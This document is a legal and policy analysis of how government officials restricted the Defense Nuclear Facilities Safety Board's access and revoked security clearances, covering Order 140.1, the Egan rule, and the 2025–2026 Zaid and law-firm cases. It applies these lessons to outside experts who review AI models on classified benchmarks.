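### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board checks safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste. Congress created it in 1988. It has five seats, and in 2019 it had about 90 staff, including resident inspectors at the sites. The Board is part of the executive branch, so its staff are less independent than university researchers, but they do not answer to the Energy Department.

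The Board can issue recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, and it can require the secretary to report to it, but it can't order the department to do anything about safety. Nearly all its influence therefore depends on what its staff can see.

#### Order 140.1

For two decades the department dealt with the Board under a manual they had first developed together in 1996. In May 2018 the department replaced it with Order 140.1, which it wrote alone. Board members saw a draft less than three weeks before the order took effect.

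The department had reasons for a change. GAO's *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) reports that the directors of the national laboratories had complained in 2017 that the Board had become the de facto regulator of everything the department did. The old manual also described the Board as able to reject the department's plans, a power that appears nowhere in the law. But GAO found that the order went well beyond correcting such errors and conflicted with the Board's founding statute and long-standing practice.

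The order's most important change was to omit the statute's guarantee of whatever access "the Board considers necessary". This let the department decide what access its own reviewer needed. The order also excluded the safety of workers on the sites and exempted facilities that the department put in its lower hazard categories. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade publication, reported that contractors had to get permission before dealing with the Board's staff.

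At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, the Board's staff had sat in on the deliberations of explosive-safety reviews since the 1990s. NNSA shut them out the month the order took effect. GAO found contractors at three sites who were unsure whether they could talk to the Board's inspectors without a federal official present. The department also stopped consulting the Board's staff while drafting its response to a recommendation about Pantex. The Board judged the resulting plan inadequate, and the department had to write another.

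#### Congress's reply, and what happened next

In December 2019 Congress amended the statute to require "prompt and unfettered access", confirm that the Board could see internal deliberations, and explicitly include workers in its remit. The secretary may now refuse information to a person only if that person lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. The Board and the secretary must each report refusals to Congress twice a year.

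The department issued a new order in June 2020 that removed the provisions GAO had objected to, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on access. For a while the arrangement seems to have worked. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024, 2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2024 or the first half of 2025.

It broke down in 2026. On 10 March two senior department officials told field offices to refer any request that might exceed the Board's authority to headquarters, and meanwhile to provide nothing. Their memorandum revives two of the restrictions that Congress had rejected:

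| Question | Order 140.1 (2018) | Statute since December 2019 | March 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the Board needs to see? | The department | The Board | The department, in doubtful cases |
| Can the Board see drafts and internal deliberations? | The department may refuse | Yes, but it may not publish them | No |
| Does the Board cover workers' safety? | No | Yes | Yes |
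| Does a low hazard category exempt a facility? | Yes | No | Not mentioned |

The officials argued that the Board only advises, that the department must protect its internal deliberations, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in April that the next sentence of the law entitles it to any weapons information it needs for its work. It added that Congress had barred it from publishing deliberative material, a rule that would make little sense if the Board could not see such material. The Board appears to have the better reading on both points. The Department of Energy's own *Desk Reference Supporting DOE Order 140.1A* had accepted that the Board could have the information it deemed necessary.

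By July the department had explicitly refused eight requests. In its report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its access problems "the most significant in its history". NNSA told the Board that experts' reviews supporting exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex were for internal use only. In March it also stopped cooperating with a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject, and four months later it had not answered. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

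The Board's account is one side of a dispute, but the department had not answered the Board's April letter, and the memorandum supports much of what the Board says. In the eight refusals, the department called the material internal, deliberative or outside the Board's remit, none of which the statute lists as a reason for refusal. None of the refusals was based on anyone's clearance. In 2020 GAO had worried about a different loophole, because some of the department's lawyers thought the need-to-know exception might cover more than an individual's duties, but the department did not use that exception in these refusals.

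The Board was also too weak to resist effectively. By July 2026 it had one member, Patricia Lee (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*), and the White House had not nominated enough people to fill the seats (Arms Control Association, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight*, 2026). Without a quorum the Board cannot issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on a campaigning website that blames administrations of both parties for the vacancies. Some department officials cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer the Board's requests. In July 2026 the Board also suspended publication of many of its routine reports on the sites (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, 2026).

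The 2019 amendments probably restrained the department for several years, and they gave the Board a clear legal text to quote when that restraint ended. But their remedy is a report to Congress, and the July report had not restored the Board's access by December 2026. A law guaranteeing AI reviewers access to classified tests could fail in the same way if officials stopped answering requests and left the reviewers' posts empty.

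### Reviewing a private company's product

Oppenheimer, JASON's members and the Board's staff mostly judged things the government owned or was paying for. When the government excluded them from a weapons programme, they could not get access elsewhere, because no private company could show them a hydrogen bomb or let them into Pantex. A reviewer whom the NSA excludes from its classified benchmark can still ask the developer for access or test the public product, so officials have less control over AI review than they had over the review of nuclear weapons.

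Private ownership also makes it harder to copy the Board's statute. Congress could order the energy secretary to open sites and files because the secretary controls them. An AI developer controls its own models, so a right of access against the NSA alone would give a reviewer only what the developer had agreed to give the NSA. She would need a second right of access against the company to see the rest.

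The government's motives also differ. The Energy Department had an obvious interest in limiting criticism of its own sites, particularly while it was trying to increase weapons production. Officials who test a commercial model may have no stake in its success and may even be glad to find a flaw. But once the government depends on the model, for example because the military has built a system around it, a finding that the model is unsafe would threaten the government's own programme. The reviewer would then be in much the same position as the Board's inspectors at Pantex.

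## The rule that courts do not second-guess clearance decisions

Congress gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a legal right to see what it needs. An outside AI reviewer has nothing comparable, apart from some protection for whistleblowers. If an agency revokes her clearance after a critical report, and the agency's own appeal panel agrees, she would have to go to court to challenge the decision. Under the Egan rule, judges do not second-guess the merits of a clearance decision. The argument for a veto assumes that officials can withdraw a named person's clearance at will and that no appeal works in time to matter. Both assumptions depend on how far the Egan rule reaches.

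### What the Supreme Court decided in 1988

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Bremerton, Washington, that repaired nuclear-armed Trident submarines. His job required a clearance. In 1983 the Navy denied him one because of convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had thought the form did not ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that he had not had a drinking problem for three years. The Navy was unconvinced and dismissed him that July.

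Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears appeals from federal employees who lose their jobs. One of the board's officials ruled that the Navy had to justify the clearance denial and had failed to do so. The full board overruled her, and an appeals court then overruled the board. The Supreme Court held 5–3 in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board had no authority to review the substance of a clearance decision, including whether Egan was a security risk. The board could check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether Egan had received the procedure required by law, and whether the Navy could have moved him to a less sensitive job.

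Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the majority opinion, began with the president's constitutional authority, as commander in chief, over access to secrets. This authority "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant", and agency heads exercise it for him. Blackmun added that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do under pressure. It can rest on facts that are not the person's fault, such as having close relatives in a hostile country, and an outside body cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. He also saw a conflict between the board's standard of proof, which would have required the Navy to prove its case on the balance of the evidence, and the principle that agencies should err towards refusal.

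Blackmun wrote that courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Those words imply that Congress could let a court or a board review clearance decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the passage about the president's own authority, but the majority did not have to resolve the conflict because it found nothing specific about clearances in the civil service law.

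Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought Congress had settled the matter by creating a separate procedure for dismissals on security grounds, with a hearing inside the agency. The Navy had chosen not to use it. White also doubted that review would endanger secrets, because Egan's case seemed to involve none, the board could inspect classified documents in private, and courts had reviewed clearance denials before without any documented harm.

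The Court did not decide whether the Navy had violated the Constitution or punished Egan for something he had said, because he claimed neither. The justices were interpreting the powers of one administrative board, so they also did not decide what a court could do or what protection an outside consultant had. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that the case was originally about what Congress had intended and that the Court strayed from that issue when it discussed presidential power. Fisher examined more than 180 later rulings and found that people had often misread the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). Whether or not they misread it, federal appeals courts have widely applied the decision to themselves as well as to the board.

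Since then, people who lose clearances have gone to court with four kinds of claim: that the agency got the facts wrong, that it skipped a required procedure, that it violated a constitutional right, and that someone other than the decision-maker broke the law.

### Claims that the agency got the facts wrong

Someone who challenges a revocation in court by arguing only that the agency misjudged her has almost no chance of winning. In a 2009 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Ginsburg recounted that the Secret Service revoked agent Sarah Oryszak's clearance after concluding that she had knowingly passed counterfeit money, and that she lost her job. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can usually set aside agency decisions that have no reasonable basis, but the D.C. Circuit treats the act as too general to cover clearance decisions because Congress did not clearly say that it should.

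This rule would leave an AI reviewer exposed to an accusation of leaking. If an agency said she had disclosed a classified test score, and she had in fact taken the number from a public benchmark, a court would decline to settle the dispute even though it was about a simple fact.

### Claims that the agency skipped a required procedure

Courts are more willing to review whether an agency followed the rules. The leading case predates *Egan* and involved William Greene, a contractor's employee whose position was closer to an outside reviewer's than Egan's was. Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearance because he had allegedly associated with Communists and visited the Russian embassy. Greene said that the suspect friends were his former wife's and that he had gone to embassies to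 sell the company's products. A review board accepted his explanation in 1952 and restored his clearance.

In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overrode that decision without a hearing. The company had to dismiss Greene, and he could not find other work in his field. He got a hearing a year later, but the officials relied on confidential reports he never saw, from people he could not question.

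The Supreme Court ruled for Greene in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). It held that, without explicit authorisation from the president or Congress, defence officials could not deprive him of his job in a proceeding that gave him no chance to confront and cross-examine witnesses. It did not hold that the Constitution always guarantees such a hearing. *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Court's decision about a cafeteria worker barred from a naval site, describes *Greene* in the same limited way, as a refusal to assume that officials had a power nobody had explicitly given them. A president can therefore respond to a ruling like *Greene* by giving officials that power in writing. Executive Order 10865 partly did so in 1960 by letting an agency head bypass the hearing it otherwise promised contractors' employees.

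People can still bring claims about procedure after *Egan*. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, the government's lawyer accepted that the board could rule on whether an employee had received an adequate chance to be heard. But a person who wins on procedure normally gets only a proper hearing before the same agency that revoked her clearance.

### The physicist who criticised the FBI

Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, the physicist whose clearance the Energy Department revoked without a hearing in 2008, made the constitutional claim an AI reviewer would probably want to make. He moved from Egypt to the United States in 1980, became a citizen in 1988 and from 1990 worked at Bettis Laboratory, which develops nuclear propulsion for the Navy. The government had re-examined his clearance at least five times and let him keep it. The facts in the Third Circuit's *El-Ganayni v. United States Department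 of Energy* (2010) come from his complaint, which the judges had to accept as true at that stage.

In June 2006 the FBI raided a Pittsburgh mosque during prayers. Two weeks later El-Ganayni, who had helped found another mosque in the city, gave a speech condemning the raid and American policy in Iraq. The next summer he found FBI leaflets recruiting Muslim informants. He told a congregation to report any crimes they knew of, but not to become informants until the FBI stopped acting like a political organisation. He was also an imam in a state prison, where officials objected to a book about Islam he had given prisoners, which described ants that burst their own bodies to spray attackers with a deadly secretion.

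On 24 October 2007 the laboratory's security manager questioned him about his speeches, the book, money he had sent to a family in Yemen, and whether he supported suicide bombing. The manager suspended his clearance at the end of the meeting. In January 2008 the department wrote to him that it had reliable information that he had a sympathetic association with a "saboteur, spy, terrorist" or another kind of person on a long list, and that he had conflicting allegiances. The letter copied this wording from the department's regulations and added no details. It offered him a hearing, and he accepted.

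After a preliminary conference, the department cancelled the proceedings. Its acting deputy secretary revoked the clearance on 19 May, certifying that the usual procedure would reveal classified information, and El-Ganayni lost his job three days later. The ACLU of Pennsylvania (2008), which filed his lawsuit, called the refusal of a hearing unprecedented. The department may have had secret evidence that justified its actions, but El-Ganayni never learned what it was.

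He asked the court for a hearing before someone neutral, not for the return of his clearance. He argued that the department had punished him for his speeches and discriminated against him because of his religion and national origin.

#### Why the speech claim failed

To win a claim of retaliation for speech, a person must show that the Constitution protected her speech and that it was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's action. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. The Third Circuit thought El-Ganayni could easily show that the First Amendment protected his speeches. But to prove the department's motive, he would have needed its documents and testimony about its reasons, and a judge or jury would then have had to decide which reasons actually motivated it. The court saw no difference between that inquiry and a review of the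 merits, which *Egan* forbids.

El-Ganayni answered that the department need not say why it considered him a risk, as long as it showed that it had acted on a judgment about risk rather than out of prejudice. The Third Circuit rejected this, relying on a 1995 Ninth Circuit case, *Brazil v. U.S. Department of the Navy*. A judge who suspects that a stated reason is a pretext has to consider how good the reason is, because a weak reason looks more like an excuse. The department's defence would have raised the same problem, since the department would have had to explain its decision in detail or at least swear that the speeches had played no part. The Third Circuit said that no court could force it to do either. El-Ganayni therefore could not win, whatever had happened, and the court dismissed the claim because "the outcome is pre-ordained".

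In a footnote, the judges left open what would happen if the energy secretary admitted revoking a clearance for a constitutionally suspect reason, such as the person's religion.

#### Why the procedural claim failed

The government conceded that courts could check whether the department had followed its own rules. But in November 2008, after the lawsuit began, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman had certified that giving El-Ganayni any of the usual procedures would damage national security. El-Ganayni argued that the secretary could not withhold them all at once, because Executive Order 12968 refers to withholding a "particular procedure". The court deferred to the department's reading, which lets an agency head remove, by signing a certificate, the procedures that judges would otherwise enforce.

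### How the D.C. Circuit closed the door on constitutional claims

Later in 1988, the year of *Egan*, the Supreme Court seemed more open to constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, a CIA employee of nine years was dismissed after telling a security officer he was gay, and he sued. A statute let the CIA's director dismiss staff at his discretion. In an opinion Blackmun joined, the Court held that the statute ruled out a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act but not constitutional claims, because Congress must be clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing those. The case went back to a trial judge, who could limit how much evidence the CIA had to hand over.

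Five years later, in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that courts can review whether the government's methods of gathering information for clearance decisions are constitutional. Unions and employees had challenged a Defense Department questionnaire that asked cleared staff about arrests, debts, drug use and mental health. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that even if the president alone decides who sees secrets, nobody would suggest that the government could search employees at random without warrants. The court then rejected the challenges. The parties had already settled a dispute over another question, which asked what organisations employees belonged to. An outside expert could probably challenge a similar question, such as one asking every AI reviewer which advocacy groups she supports, before anyone lost a clearance over the answers.

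*Greenberg* did not settle whether a person could challenge the revocation of her own clearance on constitutional grounds. Goldberg's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* (2022) notes that the D.C. Circuit, one of the most important courts for these disputes, had never considered the merits of a challenge to an individual decision. In October 2024, that court ruled out such constitutional claims.

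Jason Lee, an FBI agent of Chinese ancestry, had held a top-secret clearance since 2003. The FBI revoked it after he failed lie-detector tests in 2013 and 2014. The Justice Department's review committee ordered a third test in 2018. Before it began, Lee admitted that he had been a source for press articles criticising the FBI's use of lie detectors, and the test ended when he refused to say what else he had told reporters. The committee upheld the revocation and the FBI dismissed him. Lee sued for discrimination and for retaliation against his speech.

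The D.C. Circuit's *Lee v. Garland* (2024) held that, where Congress has not restricted the president's power over clearances, courts cannot hear constitutional claims that attack the basis for denying or revoking a particular person's clearance. Judge Gregory Katsas, who was also in the majority against Anthropic in 2026, wrote for a unanimous panel. He classed these claims as political questions, meaning questions that the Constitution assigns to the elected branches or that courts have no workable standards to answer. He reasoned that the claims fit both descriptions because the Constitution gives the president control of secrets, and because a court could not judge the government's motive, or whether its interest was strong enough, without reviewing the substance of the clearance decision, which *Egan* had said was not reasonably possible.

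Lee's three troubled lie-detector tests made him an unsympathetic plaintiff, but the holding does not depend on them and would apply equally to a reviewer with a clean record.

Katsas distinguished *Greenberg* by noting that intrusive questions harm employees whether or not they keep their clearances. He distinguished *Webster* because it concerned the CIA director's statutory power to dismiss staff, not the president's constitutional power over secrets. The *Greenberg* panel had considered that distinction and found its significance "far from evident", and had also described *Webster* as a challenge to the denial of a clearance. Since the Supreme Court has not said which reading of *Webster* is right, *Lee* is probably a less secure precedent than *Egan*.

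Other courts agree to hear these cases but reach much the same result. The Third Circuit considered El-Ganayni's constitutional claims and then dismissed them because he could not win. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Shiba v. Mullin* (2026) against a man whose clearance had stalled before he could start an immigration job. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges called the Egan rule a "nonjurisdictional limit", meaning that it restricts what a court may review rather than its power to hear the case.

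The difference could matter when an official openly admits an unconstitutional reason. The Third Circuit's footnote allows for such a case, but the reasoning in *Lee* seems to rule it out. Even so, judges in Washington found reasons not to apply *Lee* in 2025 in the cases of the lawyer Mark Zaid and the law firm Perkins Coie.

### Claims against someone other than the decision-maker

A revocation often starts with a report from a colleague, and the colleague may be lying. Wilfred Rattigan, a Black FBI official and a convert to Islam, worked at the US embassy in Riyadh. In October 2001 he accused three supervisors in Washington of discrimination. The next month one of them sent an agent to Riyadh, and the agent later wrote a memo suggesting that Rattigan was under Saudi influence. The memo mentioned his Saudi dress and parties with "nurses", a word the agent took to mean prostitutes. Rattigan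 was dating a nurse, whom he later married. Another of the accused supervisors sent the memo to the FBI's Security Division, which concluded that the allegations were unfounded and let him keep his clearance.

Rattigan sued under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, and a jury awarded him $300,000 for retaliation. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit threw out the award but let part of his claim continue. It held, by two votes to one, that *Egan* protects decisions by staff whom the agency has trained and authorised to judge clearances, but not every report from a colleague. The majority also worried that the threat of lawsuits would discourage honest reports, which Executive Order 12968 encourages even when the information is doubtful. Rattigan could therefore proceed only if he showed that employees had a retaliatory or discriminatory motive and reported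 information they knew to be false. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, dissented because he thought *Egan* protected the whole process, including the reports that start it.

The exception is narrow. The D.C. Circuit (2014) refused to apply it to an Energy Department psychologist who was authorised and trained to judge whether an applicant was suitable for certification. Title VII also covers only certain wrongs, so an AI reviewer might have a claim under *Rattigan* if a colleague lied about her because she had complained of sex discrimination, but not if he lied because her report embarrassed his project. Nor could she sue a federal official for damages under the First Amendment for such a lie, as Katsas noted in *Lee*.

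### Whether a judge could examine motive

Supporters of the Egan rule have a good argument against letting judges decide who is a security risk. Suppose an agency learns from a spy abroad that a reviewer's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. A trial could expose the spy, and the judge would have to guess how likely the reviewer was to pass on secrets. If the judge restored the reviewer's access and she leaked secrets, the agency head would be held responsible. Blackmun quoted an earlier case to support the view that whoever bears that responsibility should have the final say.

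The accountability argument is less persuasive for AI reviewers. An agency head may have to resign over a leak, but probably won't if a model proves dangerous in a way an excluded expert would have noticed. This gives even officials acting in good faith a reason to exclude too many people.

Critics of the rule mostly want judges to examine the reason for a revocation, not the holder's trustworthiness. Singh argues that courts are well equipped to decide whether retaliation prompted a revocation, and that they already have ways to protect secrets, such as limits on the evidence each side must disclose. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with four others in Zaid's case, describes a hypothetical president who revokes the clearances of all women and all Roman Catholics. A judge could see what was wrong with that order without weighing anyone's trustworthiness,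 but according to the brief, no court could intervene under the Justice Department's reasoning.

Whether a court can separate motive from risk depends on the evidence. If a reviewer published a harsh article and also hid a payment from a foreign company, a judge would have to ask whether she would have lost her clearance over the payment alone. That requires deciding how serious the hidden payment was, so the Third Circuit's objection holds. The objection is much weaker if an official has said publicly that the article was the reason for the revocation.

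The Third Circuit also went further than its reasoning required when it said that no court could make the department swear that speech had played no part. A one-sentence sworn statement would reveal no secrets and would not require a judge to weigh any risk. An official might sign a false one, but would then risk prosecution, which is more than officials risk now.

The constitutional argument for the rule also has a gap. If the Constitution gives the president exclusive control of clearances, Congress should not be able to let courts review them. Yet Blackmun's opinion left room for Congress to do so, Kavanaugh's dissent in *Rattigan* said Congress was free to change the balance, and Katsas limited his holding to cases where Congress had not acted. These opinions allow the president to act alone when Congress has not acted, but they are hard to read as giving him exclusive control.

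### What would happen to an AI reviewer

Suppose the NSA hires a university researcher as a consultant on its classified benchmark. She reports that the agency has set the threshold too high and will miss dangerous models, and then makes the same argument in a newspaper without revealing anything classified. A month later the agency revokes her clearance, calling her unreliable. On the law as it stood at the end of 2024, her claims would probably fare as follows:

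| What she argues | What a court would probably do | What the agency could do in response |
|---|---|---|
| She is reliable, and the agency is wrong | Refuse to review the decision | Nothing further |
| The agency gave her no reasons or chance to reply | Check whether it followed its own rules | Hold the hearing and reach the same result, or have its head certify that the procedure would harm national security |
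| The agency punished her for the article | Refuse to hear the claim in Washington, or dismiss it in the Third Circuit | Decline to explain its motive |
| A colleague knowingly made a false report about her | Hear it only if a law such as Title VII covers the colleague's motive | Argue that the colleague was trained and authorised to judge clearances |

An expert would have a stronger free speech claim over a newspaper article than over her classified report. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and a court might treat a paid consultant's report the same way. An expert who criticised a model only in her classified report could therefore lose on this ground even if the Egan rule did not stop courts from second-guessing clearance decisions.

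The agency could also avoid most of this by deciding that she no longer had a need to know. A court would probably not review that decision either, because *Egan* describes deciding who may have access to classified information, like granting a clearance, as a matter of broad discretion.

Even the claims that courts will hear take far longer than the 30-day testing window under Executive Order 14409. Greene lost his job in April 1953, won his case in June 1959, and was back before the Supreme Court in 1964 in *Greene v. United States*. Lee sued in 2019 and waited three years after oral argument for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Rattigan sued in 2004 and was still asking the Supreme Court to take his case when the Justice Department filed its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2016). A judge can order an agency within weeks to restore a clearance while the case continues, but only for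 someone who is likely to win, and few people are likely to win under the Egan rule.

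## The court cases of 2025 and 2026 on retaliatory revocation

Between May and December 2025, five federal trial judges in Washington ruled for lawyers who had lost clearances because of their clients or colleagues. Each judge had to explain why the Egan rule and the D.C. Circuit's 2024 decision in *Lee v. Garland* did not bar the case. The government appealed, and three D.C. Circuit judges heard all five cases on 14 May 2026. The appeals judges seem not to have ruled yet. In June the Knight Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University that filed a brief supporting the lawyer Mark Zaid, listed his case as awaiting decision, and news searches with results up to 10 November found no ruling.

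The Supreme Court would normally wait for the D.C. Circuit, and it does not appear to have taken up the dispute. Before the argument, Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* suggested that a dissent by Judge Neomi Rao could help the government ask for Supreme Court review. The trial judges' rulings stand for now, though the D.C. Circuit could overturn them at any time. An AI reviewer who lost her clearance after criticising a model would rely on those rulings.

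### Mark Zaid's case

Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades when President Trump listed him among 15 people in the memorandum of 22 March 2025. In 2019 he had represented the whistleblower whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president led to Trump's impeachment. According to *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later suggested he should be sued, perhaps for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke his clearance.

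After the memorandum, Zaid received notices from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. None of the three had assessed whether he was a security risk. The agencies would no longer show him classified documents that he had filed for clients, and he had to disregard classified information he already knew. He could not attend the classified part of a client's interview with a congressional committee, and he turned new clients away.

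Like an independent AI reviewer, Zaid worked outside the government but needed classified material to do his job. His work also put him in conflict with the officials who controlled that material. But his clients brought him his cases, so he had classified work waiting if he won, whereas a reviewer who won would still depend on an agency to invite her back.

#### How Judge Ali got past the Egan rule

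The government asked Judge Amir Ali to dismiss the lawsuit because it concerned a clearance. In his ruling of 23 December 2025, Ali distinguished an official's judgment about a person from the way the official reaches it. Under *Egan* and *Lee*, judges cannot review a prediction that someone might mishandle secrets. But in *Greenberg*, the D.C. Circuit had let employees challenge how officials gather information for such predictions, and in *Rattigan* it had let a court examine a knowingly false report from a colleague. Ali noted that the government had left both decisions out of its main arguments.

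Ali then found that nobody had made a prediction about Zaid. The government accepted that the agencies had revoked his clearance without any individual process. In the memorandum, Trump had not mentioned national security and had relied on the "national interest", which Ali considered broader and vaguer. Zaid was therefore challenging the government's refusal to give him the assessment that other people receive, not asking a judge to decide whether he could be trusted with secrets.

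On the free speech claim, the government did not appear to dispute that the Constitution protects a lawyer's petitions to the government and the courts, or that losing a clearance would deter an ordinary person from making more of them. It suggested that Trump might have acted to protect classified information, but Ali found this not credible. Given Trump's insults and the timing, he found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation.

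Ali also thought Zaid was likely to win on two other constitutional claims. The first was that the government had denied him due process, meaning fair procedure before it takes away something the Constitution protects. A clearance is not property, but the government can violate someone's liberty by shutting him out of his profession while publicly damaging his reputation. Zaid could show both, because he could no longer run his national security practice and officials had publicly accused him and others of abusing public trust. The second claim was that the revocation deprived Zaid's clients of the lawyer they had chosen.

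An AI reviewer could make the free speech claim if she had published something critical. She could make the due process claim only if officials had also accused her in public, so an agency would be less exposed to that claim if it revoked her clearance quietly. The claim about clients would not help her.

Ali also allowed a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act to go ahead, without deciding it. The government argued that a president's own decision overrides the executive orders that promise written reasons and a chance to reply. Ali answered that Trump had told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included those orders. A president could avoid this problem by expressly setting the usual procedure aside.

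Ali's analysis of the free speech claim is the part of his ruling most vulnerable on appeal. In *Lee*, the D.C. Circuit refused to examine the motive for a revocation. Ali examined the government's motive, although he described the case as being about procedure. He could do this without weighing any security risk because the government had not identified one. If an agency gave a reviewer a page of reasons, such as a foreign research partner and a late travel report, a judge could not examine the motive without weighing those reasons, and *Lee* would probably bar the claim even if they were a pretext.

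#### What the injunction ordered

Zaid had asked Ali to order the government to "immediately and fully restore" his clearance and access. Ali granted a narrower preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. He barred the White House and the relevant agencies from giving effect, for Zaid, to any revocation or denial of access made under the March memorandum. He required a bond of only $1 because the government had not shown that the order would cost it anything.

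The order expressly left agencies free to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance again for other reasons through the ordinary process. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government told Ali it would obey the order but did not rule out trying again on new grounds. A second attempt would be much harder to challenge in court. An agency could suspend his clearance, send him written reasons under the published guidelines and give him a chance to reply. His lawyers would then have to argue that *Lee* does not apply.

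A sensible reason for leaving this opening is that a year-old finding of retaliation should not protect Zaid if an agency learned next month that he had mishandled a document. But the people who disliked his work would still run the agencies deciding whether a new concern was real.

The injunction also did not protect the 14 other people named in the memorandum, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. Ali said he based his decision on evidence specific to Zaid, including his practice, his clients and the attacks on him. Each of the others would have to sue and prove a retaliatory motive in their own case. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall and others planned to do the same over separate revocations.

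### How the law firm judgments treated clearances

When four law firms sued, judges could treat the restrictions on contracts and entry to federal buildings as ordinary retaliation. Before they could rule on the clearance suspensions, they had to decide whether the Egan rule barred review.

WilmerHale found it harder to challenge its clearance suspensions than the rest of President Trump's order against it. The firm sued on 28 March 2025, and Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the parts of the order on contracts and buildings the same day. He refused to block the clearance suspensions, reasoning that clearances belonged to the executive branch and that WilmerHale had cited no persuasive authority to the contrary, according to JURIST's *US federal court partially blocks Trump order targeting prominent law firm* (2025). On 27 May, in his final opinion for the U.S. District Court for the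 District of Columbia (2025), he struck down the whole order, including the part on clearances. By then two of his colleagues had decided that they could review similar suspensions.

All four judges ended up in the same place, but for somewhat different reasons, which Ali quotes in his Zaid opinion:

| Firm and judge | Judgment | Why the court could review the suspensions | Would this help a lone reviewer? |
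|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, Beryl Howell | 2 May 2025 | Trump applied a discriminatory policy to a group and did not claim that it served national security | Only if officials had a policy against reviewers like her |
| Jenner & Block, John Bates | 23 May 2025 | Courts can hear constitutional claims about the process, and the firm's staff got no individual consideration | Yes, if the agency skipped the process |
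| WilmerHale, Richard Leon | 27 May 2025 | The firm challenged the president's process, or lack of one, and courts need not defer without limit to the "national interest" | Yes, if the agency skipped the process |
| Susman Godfrey, Loren AliKhan | June 2025 | *Lee* does not cover a blanket revocation unconnected with national security | Doubtful, because hers would not be a blanket revocation |

Howell also observed that every case in which the government had defeated a challenge to an individual decision involved trained examiners and specific findings about the person. This is a good answer to the government's precedents, but an AI reviewer's case would resemble them if a trained examiner at the NSA made findings about her.

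Bates came closest to deciding that the motive itself was unconstitutional. Axios' *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (2025) reports that he held that taking away Jenner's clearances because of the clients it served violated the First Amendment. He accepted that officials may sometimes need to consider what a person has said in order to keep secrets safe, but found that Trump's order did not do this. An agency could reasonably ask, for example, whether a reviewer had revealed a classified test score in an interview, but it could not use Bates's exception to punish her for saying that the model was unsafe.

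The judgments would help private AI testing groups most. If a president suspended the clearances of everyone at a group because one employee had written a critical article, the group could cite all four. The suspension would affect people nobody had assessed, and officials would have trouble explaining why all of them had become security risks on the same day.

### The arguments on appeal

On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals over the law firm orders, but it soon changed its mind and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. It had already filed its brief in Zaid's case in February. The court heard Zaid's case alongside the four law firm cases, and the argument lasted about two hours instead of the scheduled 40 minutes. Much of it was about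 clearances, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group.

#### The government's position

Abhishek Kambli argued for the Justice Department that a court cannot review a president's clearance decision, whatever the reason for it. His position covered orders aimed at all Asians, Hispanics, Catholics or Jews (Curriden 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*) and a president who revoked a clearance because its holder had refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

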